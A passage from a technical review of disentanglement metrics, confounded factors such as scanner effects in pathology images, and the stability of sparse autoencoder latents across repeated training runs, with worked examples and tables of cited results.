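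The lighting in Isaac3D is probably the closest of these factors to a scanner effect, because it changes the image without changing the object. But these data sets normally contain every combination of factor values equally often, so the factors are independent and the lighting is at most a nuisance factor. To imitate confounding, researchers have to resample the images so that two factors are correlated.

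### Modularity, explicitness and compactness

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, define three scores that later work has adopted. They start from a table with one row per factor and one column per latent:

NMIᵢⱼ = I(sᵢ; zⱼ) / H(sᵢ)

H(sᵢ) is the uncertainty about factor i, and I(sᵢ; zⱼ) is how much knowing latent j reduces it. An entry of 1 means the latent determines the factor, and 0 means it carries no information about the factor.

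Modularity is high when each latent carries information about only one factor. With n factors, it is

modularity = ( average over j of [ maxᵢ NMIᵢⱼ / Σᵢ NMIᵢⱼ ] − 1/n ) / (1 − 1/n)

Suppose there are only two factors, scanner and tumour, and a latent removes 60% of the uncertainty about the scanner and 20% about the tumour. Its largest entry makes up 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 of its column's total. The lowest possible share with two factors is 0.5, so the rescaled score is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5.

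Compactness applies the same calculation to the rows. It is high when each factor has its information in a single latent:

compactness = ( average over i of [ maxⱼ NMIᵢⱼ / Σⱼ NMIᵢⱼ ] − 1/m ) / (1 − 1/m)

where m is the number of latents. Explicitness measures how well a linear model can predict each factor from all the latents together:

explicitness = average over i of [ 1 − H_lin(sᵢ | z) / H_lin(sᵢ) ]

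H_lin is the uncertainty that remains under the best linear model. For a numerical factor, the term in brackets is R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

A user who wants to delete a confounder needs high modularity, because otherwise deleting the "scanner" latent also deletes evidence of tumour. If compactness is low, the deletion leaves scanner information behind in other latents. The two goals conflict when there are more active latents than factors, since either several latents must encode one factor or some latent must mix factors. Hsu and colleagues prioritize modularity. Unlike modularity and compactness, explicitness does not change when the axes are rotated, because a linear model can undo the rotation.

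The older DCI score, which Leemann and colleagues used, measures disentanglement from how heavily a predictor of each factor relies on each latent. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) gives the formula for one latent k as

Dₖ = 1 − H(R̃ₖ) / log P

where P is the number of factors and R̃ₖ lists the share of the latent's importance that goes to each of them. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important latents. If a latent's importance splits 75 to 25 between scanner and tumour, Dₖ is only 0.19, although the same split earned 0.5 under the modularity formula. When Hsu and colleagues scored the same models both ways, β-VAE averaged 0.59 for modularity and 0.37 for DCI disentanglement. The two scores ranked models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.80), but a reader cannot compare a DCI value in one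 paper with a modularity value in another.

### The 2019 benchmark

Alongside their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues ran an experiment that changed how the field judged its progress. They trained 12,600 models without labels, using six kinds of VAE, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven data sets. However, they needed the true factors to compute each of their six disentanglement scores.

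The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, less than expected. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher by chance than a run with a good one.

This would matter little if a user could train 50 models and keep the best. Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to identify the best model without labels. They compared disentanglement scores with quantities that don't require labels, such as reconstruction error and the total correlation of the latents, and found no consistent relationship.

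They also tried choosing settings on a labelled data set and reusing them elsewhere. When only the seed changed, and the data set and score stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score changed too, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even with a good setting, the user would not have known which seeds had worked.

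The independence penalty applies to the noisy values that a VAE samples for its latents, but people who use the trained model normally take the means. As Locatello and colleagues increased the regularisation, the total correlation of the sampled values generally fell while that of the means generally rose. Noise can hide dependence between the means. If the means of two latents have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, adding independent noise of variance 0.9 to each reduces the correlation to 0.09. The penalty is then small, although the means are still strongly correlated.

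Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven scores. They found that the scores differed systematically in which models count as disentangled, so a researcher's conclusion about a model could depend on the choice of score.

### A plain autoencoder with ICA

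The VAEs of 2019 are no longer the best methods on these benchmarks. Nelson and colleagues tested whether an ordinary autoencoder, with no disentanglement penalty, could match them after ICA rotated its latents. They followed the protocol in Hsu and colleagues' paper and quoted its results for the competing methods.

The table gives the average modularity, explicitness and compactness over four data sets, then modularity on each. BioAE uses constraints on activity taken from neuroscience. QLAE, Hsu and colleagues' method, limits each latent to ten learned values and uses strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights.

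| Model | Average (M / E / C) | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 / 0.76 / 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.65 / 0.83 / 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 / 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 / 0.72 / 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| BioAE | 0.54 / 0.75 / 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
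| QLAE | 0.76 / 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

ICA raises the autoencoder's average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, a large improvement for a step that takes little computation and no labels. The gain suggests that the plain autoencoder had already learned much of the right structure, but along the wrong axes.

The advantage of the autoencoder with ICA over β-VAE is less certain. Of the 0.06 difference in average modularity, 0.05 comes from Shapes3D, the simplest of the four data sets, and the two methods score almost the same on the other three. The autoencoder with ICA scores lower than β-TCVAE on MPI3D (0.44 against 0.51), but its standard error there is 0.12 over three runs, so this difference isn't clear either, and its standard error on Isaac3D is 0.17.

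The gain in explicitness from 0.76 to 0.83 is also questionable, because a rotation cannot improve a linear prediction. Nearly all of the gain comes from MPI3D, where the main table of Nelson and colleagues lists 0.40 without ICA and 0.66 with it. Their appendix lists 0.66 for both, as expected, so ICA probably did not cause this part of the gain.

QLAE does better on average than the autoencoder with ICA, but Nelson and colleagues include it only in their appendix, in a separate group of models with discrete latents. The separation is reasonable, since the factors in these data sets are also discrete, which may give such models an advantage. But it means that the plain autoencoder is the best only of the continuous methods they compared.

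All these figures are best cases, because the researchers used labels to choose among trained models. Hsu and colleagues tuned one regularisation setting per method and data set, picked the best value on two seeds and then trained five more. Nelson and colleagues trained three models at each strength of weight decay. They then used modularity, which requires the true factors, to choose the strength and which point in training to take the model from. They report the scores of those same three models, so the selection may have raised their scores slightly more. Someone with unlabelled slides could run the autoencoder and ICA but would have to guess the weight decay and the stopping point. Neither paper shows how much a bad guess would lower modularity.

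### Training on correlated factors

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied the case closest to confounding by training 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. Of these, 2,880 were VAEs trained without labels, of the same six kinds as in the 2019 benchmark.

To create the correlation, they picked images with probability

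p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A small σ makes it rare for one factor to be high when the other is low. They used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, as a fraction of each factor's range. For factors with many evenly spaced values, this works out to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. The correlation of 0.6 between tumour and scanner in the invented archive would fall between the two strongest settings.

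In theory, a VAE that assumes independent latents should have trouble separating correlated factors, because it is penalized when its latents match those factors exactly. Träuble and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous factors. Under some smoothness conditions, a model with independent latents can match the distribution of correlated data only if its latents mix the true factors. Training that rewards a close match to the data distribution therefore discourages disentanglement.

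The trained models often behaved this way. On Shapes3D, with object size correlated with viewing angle, one latent typically changed both factors along the direction of the correlation, and another changed them in the perpendicular direction. For the slides, one latent would represent "more tumour and more tint" and the other "more tumour but less tint".

Träuble and colleagues measured the mixing with a pairwise entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to assign to separate latents. The table shows the average score for the correlated pair, with the median for the uncorrelated pairs in brackets.

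| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

Entanglement rises with the correlation on all three data sets, but the effect is large only on Shapes3D. On MPI3D, entanglement rises from 0.16 to 0.20. Träuble and colleagues call the difference substantial throughout, which seems too strong for dSprites and MPI3D. The effect may be smaller on those two because the models separated their factors less well to begin with, so the correlation had less separation to undo.

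The usual scores largely failed to detect when models mixed correlated factors. Of the 180 Shapes3D models trained at the strongest correlation, the one with the highest DCI score still mixed size and angle. Six factors form 15 pairs, so an overall average can stay high even when a model fails to separate one of them. The average is then of little use if that pair is the disease and its confounder.

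Even so, the entangled models still represented both factors, but along tilted axes in the latent space. The same Shapes3D model could reconstruct a large object at a small viewing angle, a combination that almost certainly never appeared in its training data. The latents for such unseen combinations also fell where extending the pattern of the training images would place them.

A small number of labels therefore reduced the entanglement substantially. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two entangled latents and fit a linear regression that predicts the two true factors from those latents. They then replaced the latents with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score at σ = 0.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the uncorrelated pairs. At σ = 0.2 it fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels brought it only to 0.15, still twice the score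 of the uncorrelated pairs.

The linear repair failed when the mixing involved more than two latents or when a factor had no natural order, though Träuble and colleagues report that a small neural network can do better in these cases. The make of a scanner also has no natural order. More importantly, the labels must include the values of both correlated factors, so the repair works only for a confounder that somebody has already identified and recorded.

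Träuble and colleagues also tested a weaker form of supervision. They trained models on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without labelling which one, and forced the latents that seemed unchanged to agree across the pair. The pairs preserved the correlation between factors, so the training data contained no implausible combinations. Many of these models reached a perfect DCI score, regardless of how strong the correlation was. A laboratory could produce similar pairs by scanning the same piece of tissue twice under different conditions, but only for influences it can vary.

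### Methods that tolerate correlation

Later work has tried to remove the assumption that causes the conflict. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that every value of one latent can occur with every value of another, however rarely, whereas independence would also fix how often each combination occurs. This requirement is close to what Simon and colleagues assume about the true factors. The method penalises gaps in the set of combinations using the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in another. The paper reports relative improvements of more than 60% over existing methods across many kinds of correlation.

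*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also omits the independence penalty. Its method mixes latents by rules fixed in advance and favours factors that still combine into valid images. On Shapes3D, its DCI score was 0.84 with independent factors and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. This difference is smaller than the variation among its three seeds.

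It is unclear how demanding this test was, because the text describes the correlation as 0.1, which would be mild, but the table of results gives σ = 0.1. If σ means the same as in the formula of Träuble and colleagues, the correlation is about 0.94. The score is also an average over all factors, and in their study this kind of average did not reveal the entangled pair. A pairwise score would be more convincing evidence that the method separated the correlated factors.

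### Scores for dependent factors

The scores become unreliable when factors are correlated. In a perfect representation of the archive, one latent equals tumour status and another equals the scanner. The scanner latent removes all the uncertainty about the scanner, but it also removes 28% of the uncertainty about the tumour, because the two are correlated. Its largest entry is therefore 1/1.28 = 0.78 of its column's total, which gives a rescaled modularity of 0.56, slightly below β-VAE's average on the ordinary benchmarks.

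Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, make the same point with fruit. A latent that encodes the shape of a banana inevitably says something about colour, because most bananas are yellow. They propose to ask what the latent reveals about other factors once we already know its own:

I( zⱼ ; other factors | sᵢ ) = 0

The perfect scanner latent passes this test because it has the same value for every slide from scanner A, so it cannot predict which of those slides show a tumour. A latent that also encoded part of the tumour signal would fail, because its value would vary among those slides.

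Almudévar and Ortega build their measure from two broader properties. A latent z is minimal for a factor s if all its information about the image x is information about s, or I(z; x) = I(z; s). It is sufficient if it contains all the information x has about s, or I(z; s) = I(x; s). They prove that a minimal latent is unaffected by the other factors, and by any nuisance, once its own factor is fixed. They report that their measure works for independent and dependent factors, while existing measures fail when factors are dependent.

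Correlation between factors can also give a bad representation a high score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tested the scores themselves on encoders that leave out some of the factors. When the factors were correlated, R² came out too high because the regression partly predicted the missing factors from the ones that remained. If tumour and tint are numerical with a correlation of 0.6, an encoder that records only the tint still gets an R² of 0.36 for the tumour. Its average R² over the two factors is 0.68, although it captured only one of them. When one factor was a function of others, R² and DCI were instead too low for encoders that had recovered every retained factor perfectly.

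### Factors missing from the list

Failure on these benchmarks is informative because the images are clean and every factor is recorded, which leaves few explanations other than the method itself. If a method merges size and viewing angle on Shapes3D when the two are strongly correlated, a user needs a specific reason to trust it to separate tumours from tint.

Good results on synthetic data do not easily carry over to real data. Hsu and colleagues worry that they may have fitted their method to the benchmarks, in which the images contain almost no noise and the factors take discrete values, like the method's latents. They also admit that they do not understand why the method works so well.

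A more serious problem is that the scores cover only the factors that someone listed. In one of the 2019 benchmark's data sets, each shape appears on a random patch of Munch's painting *The Scream*, but the patch is not a listed factor. A latent that mixed the shape's size with the patch's brightness could therefore still get a perfect modularity score. So could a latent that responded to both the tumour and a fading scanner lamp, if the list included the tumour but not the lamp.

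Minimality partly avoids this problem because it compares a latent with one labelled factor and treats everything else in the image as unwanted. A pathologist with tumour labels could in principle detect that a tumour latent contains extra information without knowing that it came from the lamp. But the labels would have to be as detailed as the factor. If they are only "tumour" or "healthy", a latent that tracks the size of the tumour also contains extra information, and the pathologist cannot use minimality to distinguish it from one that tracks the lamp.

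## Repeated training runs and the stability of latents

If nobody recorded the fading lamp, a researcher can't score a latent against true values. They can still retrain the same method with a different random seed and check whether the latent that seemed to follow the lamp comes back. This test works on real data and needs no labels. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models.

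### Matching the latents of two runs

Two runs list their latents in arbitrary order, so researchers have to pair them up before comparing them. Each latent of an SAE has a direction, the vector that the decoder adds to its reconstruction when the latent is active. The similarity of two directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, note that pairs of random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035.

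The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents C and D from the other run, while latent B has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing A with its nearest neighbour C would leave B with D, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.65.

Most studies count a latent as having returned in another run if its cosine with its partner there is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. This threshold is far above chance but too loose for some purposes. Suppose one run finds orthogonal unit directions T for tumour and S for scanner, while another finds the equal mixtures (T + S)/√2 and (T − S)/√2. T has a cosine of 0.707 with the second mixture, and S has a cosine of 0.707 with the first, so the usual rule would count both latents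 as shared even though only the first run separated tumour from scanner. A threshold of 0.9 would reject both matches.

### Agreement and truth

If several training runs all recover the true factors, their latents must match, apart from order and sign. When the latents of two runs differ in other ways, at least one run has failed to recover the factors, but the other may have succeeded, so a latent that appears in only one run could still correspond to a true factor.

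Agreement between runs does not show that their latents are correct, because the runs share their data, architecture and assumptions, and so can share their mistakes. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoder distorted distances. The pairs with the least distortion agreed best, but they reconstructed the digits less well.

On synthetic data, agreement between training runs can be a good sign that SAEs have recovered the true directions. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known directions and trained several kinds of SAE on them. Agreement between runs correlated strongly with how well the SAEs recovered the directions (r = 0.90) and how well they recovered each direction's level of activity (r = 0.99). But the researchers chose each example's active directions independently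 of one another, so the experiment did not include confounded factors, which tend to occur together.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if it matched the same latent in the other SAE by both encoder and decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. They found that 42% of latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, only 30% of an SAE's 131,000 latents were shared.

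Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the latent was active. The latent it was paired with in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

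Overlap between runs depends heavily on the SAE's architecture. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs that penalise activity than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. They also found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this more finely by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The table compares several types of SAE by these measures. Explained variance is the share of variation in GPT-2's activations that the SAE reconstructs.

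| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of K) | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK at a similar number of active latents. A user who picks it for stability might lose a weak scanner signal that it does not reconstruct. Longer training reduced TopK's share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

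The share of latents that reappear across training runs depends heavily on the training recipe and the matching rule, so a stability figure for SAEs means little without those details. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on the third layer of Pythia-70M. With 64 latents active at once, 64% of latents reappeared in both other runs. The figure was 56% with 128 active and 3% with 256. On the same layer of the same model, Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, and fewer than 2% passed a stricter rule. Their dictionary was twice as large, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

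Still, checking stability can reveal failures in latents that have plausible explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of these latents could still score highly, but few of the latents reappeared in other runs.

### Stable subspaces

When a latent fails to return, the information it carried may still be there, divided differently among other latents. In the earlier example, call the two mixed directions a and b. Then

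aaᵀ + bbᵀ = TTᵀ + SSᵀ

Each side of this equation is the matrix that projects an activation onto the plane spanned by its two directions. The planes are identical, so deleting the plane has the same effect in both runs. Deleting a single latent has different effects in the two runs, because a and b each contain both tumour and scanner.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data. They built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, of which 80 were spread through the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the first 80 in nearly every run. They found the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered similar subspaces for them.

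Gerasimov and colleagues report a similar pattern in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable latents had an effective dimension, a measure of how many dimensions they substantially use, of 59–65% of the full space, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. The main subspace of the unstable latents in one run also fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. But a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so finding such a large subspace again is much weaker evidence than finding the same plane again. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

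The unstable latents also contributed little to GPT-2's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but switching off the unstable latents still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token loss. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned word fragments more often, and phrases less often, than explanations of stable latents.

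This only partly reassures someone looking for a confounder. The experiment drew latents at random and measured average effects, so one unstable latent could still matter a lot for a few inputs. A confounder such as a light leak that affects one image in 500 would be about as rare as these latents.

Lim and colleagues checked whether latents matched between runs were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best. The stable latents in their runs therefore seem to be the same units, rather than just nearby directions in a shared subspace, although this does not show what happened to the unstable ones.

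### Attempts to make the latents return

Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of active latents that passed the strict rule in all comparisons from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also switched off about 90% of the latents. At one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative gain than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that a smaller SAE without the penalty might learn similar latents.

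Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still describe an input with different latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Suppose both runs have learned the directions T, S and (T + S)/√2. An SAE that allows two active latents can describe a blue tumour slide as T + S or as √2 times the mixed direction. The scanner latent is active only in the first description, so a researcher who measured how often it was active could get different answers from two identical dictionaries.

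To avoid this, they require the dictionary D to roughly preserve the length of the codes z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The difference between the two descriptions of the blue slide is z = (1, 1, −√2). Its squared length is 4, but Dz is zero, so the dictionary violates the condition. Checking every possible combination of latents would take too long, so the method concentrates on combinations likely to occur in the data.

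The researchers made three cumulative changes to TopK. They let latents take negative values, then added a penalty for violating the length condition, then gave the encoder several steps to find a code. The table shows how much two runs agreed on which latents were active, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. DINOv2 is an image model.

| Model | Synthetic, random directions | Synthetic, clustered directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
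|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With length penalty | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With several encoder steps | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The full method almost solves the synthetic problem but does worse than plain TopK on both real models, which Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello attribute to optimisation difficulties. The simpler changes do help on real activations, but all three variants scored below TopK on a test of removing spurious correlations. The test deletes concepts by setting latents to zero, which may favour TopK.

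Choi and colleagues drop the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, solves a separate optimisation problem for each input to find its active latents, then corrects their strengths and updates the dictionary. It also penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions. They tested it on two language models and two image models, in 36 configurations. Agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for activity than the average of six other SAEs. The gains over the strongest competitor on each measure, which are more useful for choosing a method, were 1.9% and 13.3%.

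Their experiments also show that duplicates can inflate the agreement score. On CLIP, an image model, a version without the similarity penalty scored 0.85 for agreement between directions, but 5,564 of its latents were near-copies of others. The full method scored 0.78 and had one duplicate. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

Another option is to train several ordinary SAEs and pool their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across them, then trained the new SAEs briefly. These explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs, though the extra training made some latents less stable.

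### Agreement without matching latents

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) report that latents changed from run to run but their effects seemed to persist. They trained three small networks to solve each of six physics equations, such as the heat equation, and then trained three SAEs with 512 latents on each network. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.33 to 0.37, and 1–2% of latents had a match above 0.7. Random directions in the same 128-dimensional space would reach roughly 0.25 after optimal matching, so the dictionaries had little in common.

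Patil and colleagues then removed one latent's contribution from a network's activations and measured where the solution changed. Across the six equations, the smallest region containing 80% of the change covered 32% of the domain on average, compared with 59% when they removed a component found by ICA or principal component analysis. They report that this concentration varied little between networks on four of the six equations, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of any particular SAE.

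That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which compared networks with different seeds but intervened on only one SAE per network. It does not test whether SAEs that disagree about the latents agree about their effects. Patil and colleagues also used labels to choose the latents, by comparing their activity with known solutions. The localisation may not be specific to these latents. By the paper's own definition, their effects were less concentrated than those of similar random latents on four of the six equations, though Patil and colleagues describe the same numbers as an advantage. Any latent that is active in only a small region will have a localised effect, whatever it represents.

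Nelson and colleagues compared whole representations instead of individual latents. For pairs of independently trained models, they measured the average distance between the models' representations of the same inputs, as a fraction of the representation's diameter. They measured this distance after reordering the coordinates, after the best rotation, after the best linear map, and after applying ICA to each model.

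| Pair of models | Reordering only | Best rotation | Best linear map | ICA | Share of rotation's gain from ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 (an image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

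The last column is

(reordering error − ICA error) / (reordering error − rotation error)

For Pythia, this is (0.219 − 0.202)/(0.219 − 0.150) = 25%. Nelson and colleagues call the best rotation supervised because fitting it requires both models' representations of the same inputs, though it uses no factor labels. ICA finds its axes in each model separately, and the comparison uses paired inputs only to match those axes afterwards.

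ICA recovered a useful part of the alignment but missed 41% to 75% of the gain from the rotation. The overall arrangement of inputs was more consistent across models than the choice of axes. These percentages are averages over all coordinates, measured on the training data, so they don't show whether any particular axis reappeared.

### Looking for a scanner or batch signal

None of these experiments followed a known scanner or batch effect through repeated runs, but they suggest how to look for one. A single latent is often the wrong target, because a batch effect can span several directions. The average embeddings of five laboratories, for example, can differ along up to four independent directions, and no single latent can represent them all. The average embeddings of two scanners differ along only one direction, but an SAE may still split the effect among several latents, especially if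 a scanner's tint looks different on different kinds of tissue.

A researcher could look for a small group of latents that spans the same subspace in every run, and check that removing that subspace always changes the classifier's output in the same way. This makes the result less dependent on the axes learned in any one run, but it also increases the risk of removing disease information along with the scanner effect. In the earlier example, both runs recover the same plane, which contains the tumour direction as well as the scanner direction. Repeating the training cannot identify the scanner direction within that plane. Identifying it requires further assumptions, a record of the scanner, or an experiment that varies the scanner.

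A latent found in one run is only a candidate confounder. Two more runs are a weak check, because a latent that returns only 22% of the time still has about a 5% chance of returning in both (0.22² ≈ 0.05). To support the claim that a latent returns at least 95% of the time, at the same 5% level, we would need to see it return in all of 59 further runs.

Lim and colleagues offer a way to choose candidates with less compute. They predicted a latent's stability from six of its properties in a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 when they used only how often the latent was active. The best single predictor was how close the latent's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Contrary to their expectation, crowded latents reappeared more often than isolated ones. They needed repeated runs to train the predictor, but it worked nearly as well on larger models of the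 same family. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.772 when they rescaled the six properties for the new model and 0.414, worse than guessing, when they did not.

Changing the seed is also a fairly weak test. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data and their order fixed. With the slides from the two hospitals, every run would train on the same correlation of 0.6 between tumour and scanner, and could produce the same error. Retraining on an archive where the scanners are distributed differently would be more informative. A latent that mixes tumour and tint because they occur together should change when that association changes, while a latent that follows only the scanner is more likely to reappear.

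## Studies of microscopy, pathology and medical images

Pathology is a good field for testing whether a real model has picked up a technical signal, because hospital archives usually record where each slide came from. Researchers can leave this record out while they build a representation, then use it to check the result. Most of the evidence concerns pathology foundation models. Developers train these models without diagnostic labels, on a few thousand to more than a million slides, and other researchers reuse them unchanged. A typical user cuts a slide into small patches, computes an embedding for each and trains a small classifier on the embeddings.

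### Hospital signals in pathology models

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine histopathology foundation models on lung tumour slides from five sources and lymph node slides from breast-cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals. They computed embeddings for roughly 50,000 patches per source, trained simple classifiers to predict the source from them, and tested the classifiers on patients absent from the training data. A linear classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly for the lymph node slides. From most models' embeddings, it also identified the source of the lung slides with over 90% accuracy, where chance would give about 20%.

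Stain colour is an obvious possible cause of the differences between hospitals, so Kömen and colleagues repeated the experiment after two standard colour corrections, which shift each patch's colours towards a reference. For most models, the linear classifier was still over 97% accurate at distinguishing the two hospitals and over 80% accurate at distinguishing the five sources. The corrections affected classifiers that compare distances between embeddings more. Kömen and colleagues infer that colour correction removes the most prominent parts of a hospital's signature and leaves subtler ones. They also found hospital differences along several principal components, so a single latent would probably miss part of a hospital's signature.

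A signal can be easy to read without being prominent. To measure prominence, de Jong and colleagues looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch in their data and computed a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

A value below 1 means that patches are closer to others from their own centre than to others of their own cancer type. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI 0.88 and Virchow 0.93. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The scores below 1 are probably too high. Each slide supplied ten patches, and neighbours from the same slide share both centre and cancer type, so they add equally to both counts and pull the index towards 1.

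For every model tested, a linear classifier identified the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. Even for Virchow2, its accuracy was 95.7% for the centre and only 78.6% for the cancer type. A high index therefore means that biology dominates the nearest neighbours, but the embedding may still contain information about the centre.

The two groups then collaborated on *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 20 models on 28 biological classes from 34 centres. It found robustness deficits in all 20 and large differences between models. Nature Communications published the study on 11 June 2026, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reproduces one of its results, that for every model, linear classifiers could identify which centre most patches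 came from. More robust models and corrections applied afterwards considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it.

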